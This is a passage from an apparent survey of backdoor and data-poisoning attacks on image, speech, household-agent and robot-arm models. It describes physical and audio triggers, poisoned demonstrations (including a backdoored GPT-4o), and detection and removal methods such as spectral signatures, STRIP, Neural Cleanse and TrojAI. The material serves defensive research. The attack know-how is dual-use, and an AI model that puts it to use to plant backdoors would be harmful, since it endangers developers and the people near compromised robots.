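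The attacker must also know what type of network the developer will use. In the later tests with the tennis ball, pictures designed on one type of network succeeded 81.5% of the time against the same type and at most 0.4% against three others. Designing the pictures on all four types together raised success to 87–94% for three types and 37% for the fourth.

### What a room does to a sound

A sound trigger has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. In open air, the power that reaches the microphone falls with the square of the distance. If a trigger arrives with one thousandth of the power of somebody's speech, moving the attacker's loudspeaker twice as far from the microphone reduces that to one four-thousandth, as long as the person speaking stays put. Indoors, echoes off the walls reduce this loss but also blur the sound over time.

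Listeners in the *FlowMur* study mostly failed to notice triggers with a thousandth of the speech's power. A trigger that quiet is easily lost over distance or in background noise. A louder one is easier for a model to detect, but people can hear it, so it has to sound like an ordinary noise.

An attacker could instead choose a pitch above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20,000 hertz, but a digital recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. Many speech models use audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which limits them to sounds below 8,000 hertz, and recording equipment normally filters out anything higher before sampling. At 44,100 samples a second the limit is 22,050 hertz, which leaves a narrow inaudible band, but many small loudspeakers and microphones perform poorly in that range.

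An experiment that adds the trigger directly to audio files skips all these steps, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well the trigger would work when played in a room. The same applies to newer audio-language models, which take in speech and answer in text, because their input comes through the same equipment.

### When the target output is a series of movements

A classifier gives one answer for each picture, but a robot's model chooses a series of movements, each based on the result of the last. Researchers train such models on demonstrations, which are recordings of a task that include the camera pictures, the instruction and the movements. In a poisoned demonstration, the trigger is in view and the robot does what the attacker wants instead of following the instruction.

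An attack that requires a robot to carry out several steps can fail at any of them. If a plan has nine steps and each independently has a 95% chance of going right, the whole plan succeeds 63% of the time. The real figure may be higher because robots can sometimes recover from a mistake, but the attack still needs more than a brief effect on the model.

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it carry out the attacker's task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes for GoBA, an earlier attack. In one set of simulated tasks, the trigger made the robot fail its instructed task 94.2% of the time, but the robot completed the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. Success rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if they count the same outcome.

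#### Household agents

In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that do chores in two household simulators. The model receives the current camera view and a written record of its past actions, then picks its next action from a list. In one simulator, the sight of a knife was meant to make the agent pick it up and put it on the sofa. In the other, the agent was meant to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Once the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to follow the attacker's plan to the end.

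With two open models, the attack succeeded between 59.2% and 80.8% of the time, and successful attacks took nine steps on average. After an extra stage of training on matched scenes with and without the object, the agents never started the attacker's plan without the trigger. With ordinary fine-tuning alone, one model started the plan in 81.3% of the tests without a trigger, which a user would quickly notice. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers could train only with ordinary fine-tuning, carried out the attack 32.4% of the time in one simulator and 55.8% in the other.

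The backdoored open models completed 18% to 34% of their ordinary tasks. The same models completed 17% to 32% after fine-tuning without a backdoor, so the backdoor did not noticeably reduce performance. The backdoored agents were much better at the attacker's task than at their users' tasks, probably because only the users' tasks varied. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones now exist, so the low scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how well current household agents perform.

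#### Robot arms

The other studies attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. All of these studies used LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compared existing attacks and found that most only made the robot fail or freeze. Their own attack made the robot carry out a chosen sequence of movements when two triggers appeared together, a popcorn container on the table and the word "magic" in the instruction. In simulation, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, it succeeded an average of 58.4% of the time across three models, compared with 66.7% for the word alone and 46.2% for the object alone. By task type, the average with both triggers ranged from about 82% on the tasks that vary the object to 28% on the longest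 and most varied ones.

The researchers then tested a real Franka arm, using a blue cube as the trigger instead of the popcorn container. One model learned to put fried chicken in a rubbish bin instead of doing its assigned task, and another learned to put it on a plate. The two attacks succeeded 50% of the time on average. TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the gripper let go, succeeded 94% of the time in simulation but only 20% on the real arm. Its trigger was a red dot digitally added to the camera image in simulation and the physical cube on the real arm, which may explain part of the drop.

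An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, used triggers that would look normal in a kitchen or an office, such as an upturned cup or a plant in the background. The backdoor either sent the robot arm to a fixed position or shifted its movements slightly so that it missed its target. They poisoned 10% of the demonstrations, and in simulation the attack succeeded 57.8% to 100% of the time, depending on the trigger and the tasks. They also demonstrated the attack on a real Franka arm in desktop and kitchen scenes.

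An and colleagues count any failure of the instructed task as a successful attack, including failures that would have happened anyway. On the hardest set of tasks, the unpoisoned model failed 14.8% of the time, so the attack success rate of 64.4% there overstates the trigger's effect. On two easier sets, the unpoisoned model failed less than 5% of the time, so success rates of up to 100% are much stronger evidence that the trigger works.

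They chose visual triggers partly because an unpoisoned model ignored extra words in its instructions. That test doesn't show whether a poisoned model could learn to respond to a word, and Li and colleagues' results show that it can. Their more convincing reason for choosing visual triggers is that an attacker would find it hard to slip a word into somebody else's instruction unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations to make the arm pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate. In simulation, the attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average over four models and four sets of tasks. With each method they examined, the arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object, but older attacks often failed at later steps. GoBA, for example, failed between lifting the object and releasing it in about half of its trials.

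Their real-robot test used a small six-jointed arm, four tasks, and 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each task. With the trigger, a blue cup, added to the scene, the arm put the cup on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for an unpoisoned model. The cup therefore raised the backdoored arm's failure rate by about 50 percentage points, from 40% to 90%. The two-trial difference between the models suggests that the backdoor does little harm to normal performance, but a test of this size could easily miss a loss of ten percentage points.

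The table puts the results side by side. Figures in brackets are for models without a backdoor, where the studies compare them.

| Study | Setting | Attacker's goal | Attack success | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Two household simulators, open models | Move a knife or drop a vase | 59.2–80.8% | 18–34% (17–32%) |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated arm | Carry out a chosen sequence | 58.4% | 74.7% |
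| Li and colleagues | Real arm | Put food in a bin or on a plate | 50% | 60% |
| An and colleagues | Simulated arm, object and scene triggers | Make the instructed task fail | 57.8–100% | 79.1–98.8% (85.2–98.8%) |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated arm | Put the trigger object on a plate | 78.2% | 87.4% (91.2%) |
| Huang and colleagues | Real arm | Put a blue cup on a plate | 57.5% | 60% (62.5%) |

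The bracketed 91.2% comes from other researchers' published tests, which may have used different procedures, so the apparent loss of 3.8 points is approximate.

### From the laboratory to a working robot

Li and colleagues' attack needs only poisoned data, but in the other three robot attacks the attacker also controls the training. Zhan and colleagues, and An and colleagues, imagine an attacker who fine-tunes a model, publishes it as an improved version and waits for developers to download it. As with WaNet, the success of an attacker who controls training is weak evidence that someone could succeed just by slipping poisoned examples into a shared collection, even when the poisoning rate is as low as Huang and colleagues' 1%.

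Huang and colleagues' comparisons with earlier work show more about what poisoned data alone can do. When they adapted Li and colleagues' attack to their own tasks and poisoned 1% of the data, it succeeded 15.5% of the time on average. Li and colleagues had reported 61.1% for one model with 2% of the data poisoned. Some of the gap may be because Li and colleagues chose target movement sequences from the same collection of tasks, so the clean demonstrations may already have taught the model most of the movements.

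The choice of object also matters. On one set of simulated tasks, Huang and colleagues' full method succeeded 86.4% of the time. When they used the trigger object without adapting its appearance to the model, success fell to 20.4%, even though the attacker still controlled the training. This is a reason to doubt that an arbitrary object would work as well with so little poisoned data.

Some of the simulated tests did vary the scene. An and colleagues moved their upturned cup to other positions and resized it to between half and twice its original size, and the attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time. An upright cup, or one lying on its side, made the robot fail only about 10% of the time. Zhan and colleagues put knives in unlikely places such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets, and their agents started the attacker's plan 92.3% of the time. But starting the plan is easier than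 finishing it, and a simulator leaves out much of the variation in real camera images.

The real robot arms performed only a few prepared tabletop tasks, and Huang and colleagues did not test new surroundings or new arrangements of objects. In both real-robot studies that reported success rates, the arms failed about 40% of their ordinary tasks, which would make them too unreliable for most jobs. But better models might not be safer. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the weakest model completed 76.5% of its ordinary tasks before poisoning and the strongest completed 97.1%, yet the attack succeeded about equally often against both, at 75.3% and 79.0%.

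## Screening training data and incoming inputs

A developer can look for poisoned examples in the collected data before training or while the model learns, and can check inputs once the model is in use. Every check relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples or triggered inputs differ from ordinary ones. A check's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples or triggered inputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

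### Records, hashes and labels

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who handled it and what they changed. A developer who finds one poisoned example can use the record to remove everything else from the same supplier, but the record doesn't show whether an example is poisoned. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend provenance controls for downloaded models, because an attacker who edits a model's weights may leave no trace in any training data.

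Cryptographic hashes detect any picture replaced after the maintainer lists it, but strict checking also rejects pictures that websites have harmlessly resized. A perceptual hash, designed to stay the same through small changes, would cause fewer false alarms, but Carlini and colleagues conclude that it would give little protection because attackers can fool it.

Reviewing labels, starting with the pictures that a cleanly trained classifier finds hardest, can expose mislabelled examples but will usually miss clean-label poisoning.

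### Poisoned examples that stand apart inside the network

A developer can train a model on all the collected data and then examine how the model represents each example. A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign may both be labelled "speed limit", but the network relies on different evidence for each. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) use this difference to separate such examples in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They take the outputs of the last layer before the class scores, reduce them to ten numbers per picture, and run a standard algorithm that divides each labelled class into two groups.

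The algorithm produces two groups even when a class is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A quick check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes in the study split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poisoned examples split 85 to 15. But a class with 30% poisoned examples split 71 to 29, much like the most uneven clean classes. A slower but more reliable test is to train another model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the new model labels most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

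With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the grouping was correct for 99.97% of examples. Grouping the raw pixels the same way was correct for only 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. All the image tests used visible patches and false labels, which should make poisoned examples relatively easy to separate.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) shows how much detection by clustering depends on the data. In a set of chest X-rays, 471 poisoned images made up 28% of the target class. Over five training runs, clustering found between 466 and 471 of them, with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, where poisoned images made up half the target class, clustering flagged nothing in any of five runs. The method flags a group only if it is clearly the smaller one, so it fails when the groups are equal. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the false-alarm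 rate could reach 3%, depending only on the random starting point of training.

### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for outliers instead of dividing it into groups. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data and record its internal representation of every example.
2. For each class, calculate the average representation and subtract it from every example. This is called centring.
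3. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Measure how far each example lies along that direction, and square the result to get its outlier score.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores from each class and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose the class "speed limit" contains eight clean pictures and two poisoned ones, and the network represents each picture with two numbers. The first number averages 5 over all ten pictures, and the second averages 3.

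| Pictures | First number | Second number | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | 4 | 0 | −1, −3 | 9 |
| 2 clean | 6 | 0 | 1, −3 | 9 |
| 2 clean | 4 | 2 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 clean | 6 | 2 | 1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | 5 | 11 | 0, 8 | 64 |

The average squared distance from the mean is 0.8 for the first number and 16.8 for the second. The two numbers don't vary together, so the direction of greatest variation is that of the second number, and each picture's score is the squared distance of its second number from the mean. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times as many examples as the developer thinks an attacker could have poisoned. Here the developer assumes at most two, and so removes three pictures, the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

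They prove that the method can separate the two kinds of example if

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where d is the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each kind. In the example, d is 10, σ² is 1 and ε is 0.2, so d² is 100 and needs to be at least 30. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, d² would have to be at least 600, so the two averages would have to be about 4.5 times as far apart as with 20%. Separation may still happen below this limit, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

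In tests on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned pictures, one pass usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case Tran and colleagues report for their main network, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method removes pictures from every class. With a limit of 500, it removes 750 pictures from each of the ten classes, or about 15% of CIFAR-10, and at least 93% of those are clean. Accuracy on clean test pictures still stayed between 92% and 93%.

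### How well these filters work on other triggers

Li and colleagues, who developed Anti-Backdoor Learning, used activation clustering and spectral signatures to pick out the most suspicious 1% of CIFAR-10. Both methods were accurate against two patch attacks but poor against four others, including blended patterns and sinusoidal stripes. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering also separates poisoned examples poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture.

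A test on spoken commands had worse results. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings but 43% of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after either filter, so even the 30% of poisoned recordings that spectral signatures missed were enough to create the backdoor. Both filters worked somewhat better when the trigger was louder.

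Abad and colleagues found similar variation when they tested 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. How well a defence worked depended substantially on the set-up, so success against a patch on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it will work against a different trigger or on a different dataset.

### Isolating examples during training

Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the fact that models tend to learn triggers early, which makes the loss on poisoned examples fall unusually fast. Removing every example with a low loss would be unreliable, because the loss on many clean examples also falls, and some attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples before selecting any.

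For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, training lowers an example's loss as usual while the loss is above 0.5, but raises it if it falls below 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the label a probability of about 61%. Most clean examples stay around this level, while poisoned examples tend to fall below it because the model learns them quickly. The developer then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the remaining 80 passes, the model trains normally on the other 99%, but it trains to raise the loss on the 1% that were set aside, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target label.

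The isolated set doesn't have to contain every poisoned example. When 10% of the data is poisoned, isolating 1% of the data leaves at least nine-tenths of the poisoned examples in the training set. On CIFAR-10 at that poisoning rate, the defence still reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without it. Blended patterns were harder to remove, and attacks using them still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on GTSRB. Li and colleagues suspect these patterns resemble features of ordinary pictures.

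The method isolates 1% of the data even when nobody has poisoned it. On clean CIFAR-10 data, 500 ordinary pictures would go through the reversed training, and accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4%. If an attacker had poisoned only 50 pictures, at least 90% of the isolated pictures would be clean. The main results used a 10% poisoning rate, so they provide little evidence about such small attacks.

### A guarantee from voting

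*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much each poisoned example can do, without trying to identify which examples are poisoned. It divides the training set into separate slices, trains one model on each slice, and has the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice based only on the example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one slice, one model and at most one vote.

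Suppose 50 models classify a picture of a stop sign. Thirty vote for "stop", 14 for "speed limit" and 6 for "warning". If an attacker switches eight votes from "stop" to "speed limit", the two classes tie at 22. The method breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in its list. If that is "stop", the answer is guaranteed to withstand eight changes to the training data. Otherwise, it is guaranteed to withstand seven.

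In general, an answer with n₁ votes is guaranteed against

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

changes, where n₂ is the number of votes for a rival class and t is 1 if that rival would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. The brackets mean rounding down, and the guarantee uses the rival that gives the smallest result. An altered picture counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one slice and the altered version may appear in another. Eight changes therefore cover eight added pictures but only four altered ones.

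The guarantee applies to one exact input. If somebody puts a sticker on the stop sign, the developer has to count the votes again for the new picture. If the result is still 30 to 14, and the attacker made no more than eight changes to the training data, then models trained on the clean data would also have classified the picture with the sticker as "stop". That answer could still be wrong, because a sticker that hides most of the sign could make even cleanly trained models vote for "speed limit". *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

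Training each model on a small part of the data lowers accuracy. The table shows results for ordinary test pictures. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half the test pictures still had a correct, guaranteed classification.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
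| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |

On CIFAR-10, the proof covers at most nine changes, far fewer than the 75 mislabelled pictures that Turner and colleagues needed for a very effective attack. Voting might still stop an attack that makes more than nine changes, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the pictures and use only the labels in its own slice. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 89.0% accuracy and guaranteed half the test pictures against 392 false labels. That is more than the roughly 50 false labels the clean-image attack GCB used on CIFAR-10, but the condition about the trigger still applies.

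Later work has tightened these guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each training example to several models by a fixed rule, which makes it possible to prove resistance to larger attacks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals with exact guarantees, which give the largest number of false labels an answer can withstand rather than a conservative lower bound.

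### Testing inputs while the model is in use

A user who receives a finished model may have no training data to filter but can still check each input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mixes the input with many clean pictures and checks whether the model's answer changes. Mixing a clean stop sign with other pictures should produce varied or uncertain answers. If the sign has a strong trigger, the trigger usually remains in the mixtures, and the model keeps giving the target output.

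STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a model is uncertain. For N mixtures, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σ Σ y log₂ y,

where y is the probability of a class and the sums run over all classes and mixtures. If the model divides its probability equally between two classes for every mixture, the score is 1. If it gives one class 99% and another 1%, the score is about 0.08. The user sets the threshold with clean pictures, for example so that only 1% of them score below it.

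At that setting, STRIP detected every triggered picture in the main CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests. It missed 1.85% of triggered pictures on MNIST with a square trigger, although Gao and colleagues state in the text that misses stayed below 1%. STRIP relies on the trigger working on any picture. They acknowledge that it seems ineffective against source-specific backdoors unless the user already has triggered examples.

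*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the picture instead. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped at 255, and counts how many of the five copies get the same label as the original. A pixel of 40 becomes 120, then 200, then 255 in the remaining three copies. Ordinary pictures tend to lose their original label as detail disappears, while triggered pictures tend to keep the target label.

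AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered picture a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of 0.933 over six attacks when it could use some clean pictures, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. STRIP did slightly better against a standard patch (0.989 versus 0.971) but failed against warping (0.475 versus 0.925).

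A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful at a low false-alarm rate. SCALE-UP's basic score has only six possible values, from zero matching copies to five. If more than 1% of clean pictures get the highest score, no threshold can flag anything while keeping false alarms at or below 1%.

*IDEA* (2026) tested detectors on AI agents that operate software through the screen. With a target of 1% false alarms, SCALE-UP never raised an alarm. STRIP detected 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger, at an actual false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of those with any other kind of trigger. A general vision-language model used as a judge detected 48.1% of pop-up triggers and at most 2.8% of any other kind.

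Results for sound are similarly uneven. In *STEP* (2026), a study of speaker recognition, STRIP had an AUROC of nearly 1 for a steady tone and for a natural sound added to speech. SCALE-UP scored 0.5 on all seven attacks, because making a recording louder didn't strengthen the trigger's effect as brightening a picture can. TeCo, which compares a model's answers after different kinds of distortion, scored below 0.25 on six of the seven. It usually rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones, because its distortions damaged ordinary speech more than they damaged the triggers.

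*TED++* (2025) describes IBD-PSC and TED as the most effective of the detectors that preceded it. IBD-PSC scales up the model's weights instead of the pixel values, which avoids the cap on brightness but requires access to the model. However, *RPP* (2026) found that IBD-PSC, STRIP and SCALE-UP did much worse when some classes had far more training examples than others, as in many real datasets. Attacks designed to evade a particular detector also often succeed.

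### Purifying inputs

*SemPurify* points out that flagging an input leaves the user without an answer. Purification instead changes the input to remove any trigger and then classifies the result. JPEG compression is a crude form of purification.

Some methods repair only the part of the picture that seems to contain a trigger. TRIM, from *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), selects candidate regions and repaints each one in a copy of the picture. If repainting a region changes the model's answer, TRIM repaints that region in the final version. This leaves most of the picture unchanged, but repainting the word on a stop sign could also change the answer, so the method depends on how well it excludes ordinary objects when it selects candidates.

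Local repairs are less suitable for warps and blended patterns, which have no single region to repaint. Newer methods instead purify the whole picture by running it through a diffusion model, an image generator that can restore a picture after noise has been added. *ODPure* (2026) describes a trade-off in which weak purification leaves the trigger working, while strong purification destroys edges and textures that the model needs. This loss matters most for systems that must locate objects precisely. Purification has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, so the comparable measure is the drop in accuracy on clean inputs.

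The automated methods also differ in what they require.

| Method | Access needed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training data and the network's internal outputs | Another training run to test suspect groups |
| Spectral signatures | The same, plus a limit on the number of poisoned examples | A second full training run |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Control of training | Slightly lower accuracy on clean data |
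| Deep Partition Aggregation | Control of training | Many models to train and run; often much lower accuracy |
| STRIP | The model's probabilities and some clean pictures | 6.1 milliseconds on top of 4.6, with ten mixtures |
| SCALE-UP | The model's labels; clean pictures are optional | About 5% more time if the copies run together |
| TRIM | The model's answers | Several extra queries per picture, and an image generator for large pictures |

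### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a developer uses a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate to screen a million pictures, 100 of which are poisoned. The detector wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean pictures. Even if it also finds all 100 poisoned pictures, only about one in 101 flagged pictures is poisoned.

The same detector looks far better in a test with a poisoning rate of 10%. If 100,000 of the million pictures were poisoned and the detector found them all, it would also flag 9,000 clean ones, so 92% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned. Many published evaluations use rates this high.

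For training data, the false alarms may be acceptable. The developer can discard all 10,099 flagged pictures and lose about 1% of the dataset, although this could matter more if most of the pictures came from one rare class. Missed poisoned examples are a greater concern, since a few dozen can be enough for some attacks.

When a system screens inputs to a model in use, each false alarm is a legitimate request that it refuses or sends to a person. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that handles a million pictures a day would have about 10,000 false alarms daily, even if nobody attacked it. If 100 of the million pictures contained triggers, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct.

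Most tests are too small to confirm such a low false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean pictures in each of their main tests, and in some cases a suitable threshold gave no false alarms. But a detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of clean pictures, or 1,500 in a million, would also give none in about one in 20 such tests.

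## Detecting and removing a backdoor in a trained model

People who download a trained model often have neither its training data nor an example of the trigger, and may have only the weights and a small set of pictures they know to be clean. They can still look for a backdoor, because in a backdoored model the same small change makes the model assign almost any input to one class.

### Searching for a trigger, class by class

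*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for a backdoor by measuring how much pictures have to change before the model assigns them all to one class. Making a clean road-sign model classify every picture as a speed-limit sign requires changing a large part of each picture. In a backdoored model, a change no larger than the trigger sticker is enough. The user doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method looks for the smallest such change for every class and checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others.

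The method describes each candidate trigger by a pattern, Δ, and a mask, m. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

This is Chen and colleagues' blending formula with a separate blend ratio for each pixel. The sum of the mask values, |m|, measures the size of the change, so a patch that overwrites nine pixels has size 9. For each class t, the user looks for the m and Δ that minimise

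ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean pictures. The loss ℓ is small when the model assigns the changed pictures to class t, and the other term penalises large changes. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ during the search so that the change still sent more than 99% of clean pictures to the class.

The user then has one size per class and needs to decide whether the smallest is abnormal. Suppose a model has seven classes and the search gives these sizes:

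| Class | Size of smallest change | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 12 | 68 | 5.7 |
| Yield | 70 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Warning | 76 | 4 | 0.3 |
| No parking | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 85 | 5 | 0.4 |
| No entry | 88 | 8 | 0.7 |
| One way | 97 | 17 | 1.4 |

The median size is 80, and the median of the seven distances from it is 8. Multiplying 8 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 11.9. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 11.9. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its size is below the median, so it flags "speed limit". If that class had needed a change of size 60, its index would have been only 1.7, and the model would have passed.

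Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They had poisoned four themselves, with a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The other two were face-recognition models from another research group, with triggers covering 7%. Every backdoored model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean version had one above 2.

The test can also flag clean classes. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or about 29 in a model with 1,283 classes. In the backdoored model with that many classes, the test wrongly flagged 23, although it flagged none in the clean version. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the rest.

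The search doesn't always recover the attacker's trigger. For the digit classifier, it found 12 of the square's 16 pixels in the right corner. For the two models from the other group, it found patterns about 6 and 11 times smaller than the real triggers, in different parts of the picture. Those patterns still produced the target output, so they were good evidence of a backdoor, but a defender couldn't reliably infer the real trigger from them.

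### Why the search suits small patches

The formula for x′ can only describe one fixed pattern in one fixed place, such as a patch. A faint pattern over the whole picture also fits the formula, but its size is much larger than a small patch's. A pattern blended at 0.2 over a CIFAR-10 picture has a size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, compared with 9 for a three-by-three-pixel patch.

Reconstruction is less suited to warps, because the pixel changes depend on the picture and no single pattern Δ reproduces them. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues similarly criticize existing methods for assuming a static pattern and missing triggers such as a change of artistic style. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction works on reusable patches but works poorly when each picture has its own trigger.

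In a competition described by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, teams produced pictures of triggers reconstructed from a backdoored image classifier. 100 people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With one team's pictures, between 17% and 92% of people recognised each of the four patches, but only 5% to 27% recognised each of the four style changes. The team had designed its method mainly for patches, but most of its rivals also did poorly on styles. The competitors already knew these triggers, so finding an unknown one would probably be harder.

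Neural Cleanse also needs the target class to stand out from the others. On GTSRB, it failed when a patch covered more than about a fifth of the picture, or when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. To find a source-specific backdoor, the user has to search every pair of source and target classes separately, which on GTSRB means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

### Scanning models at scale: the TrojAI programme

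IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to test whether software could automatically detect backdoored models. The programme's test teams made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted scanners, which NIST ran offline on models withheld from the teams.

The table shows the highest score that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction in each of eight rounds. AUROC here measures how well a scanner separates backdoored models from clean ones.

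| Round | Models in the test | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
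| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These are good scores for hidden models, but they depended heavily on the scanner. In the February 2021 round, another team's reconstruction method scored 0.61. Teams could submit to the same hidden test about every 12 hours, so some may have tuned their scanners to it. The perfect score in the last round was based on only 12 models. Four scanners had perfect scores, but when the test teams ran them on language models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst did little better than guessing.

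The other main approach, weight analysis, never runs the model. A team collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, calculates statistics of their weights, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The method is fast and works well on small models when the team has enough examples. It's also easier when the attacker started from a public model, because the scanner can compare the suspect model's weights with the original's. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex models, where the backdoor's effect on the statistics was too small to stand out. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computing but was arguably more successful.

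Many of the false alarms occurred because an ordinary feature, such as the grass in most pictures of cows, can act like a trigger in a clean model. Scanners were also sensitive to how the test teams had trained the models, including settings such as the learning rate, and a scanner built for one kind of task needed substantial work before it could handle another. The scores are also a poor guide to false alarms in a public collection, where backdoors are probably much rarer than in these tests. The programme didn't test models for sound or speech.

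### Pruning, fine-tuning and distillation

A user who finds a backdoor can reject the model, but may have no replacement and no data to train one. Repair methods try to remove the backdoor without changing the model's other behavior.

Pruning switches off units by setting their output to zero. Fine-Pruning targets units that stay inactive on clean pictures, since a unit that responds only to the trigger does nothing for the ordinary task. The user then fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on clean examples. Pruning is difficult because networks are redundant. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 1% of units that responded most to the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor. But in one layer of their GTSRB model, they had to prune about 30% of the units to stop the attack, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 percentage points.

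Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone often fails because those pictures don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to change its response to it. After one pass through a clean sample, Wang and colleagues' four patch attacks still succeeded more than 93% of the time. Adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the sample while keeping the correct labels worked much better, because it teaches the model to ignore the trigger. On GTSRB, this reduced attack success from 97.4% to 0.1% and clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. In the model with 1,283 faces, attack success fell from 97.2% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

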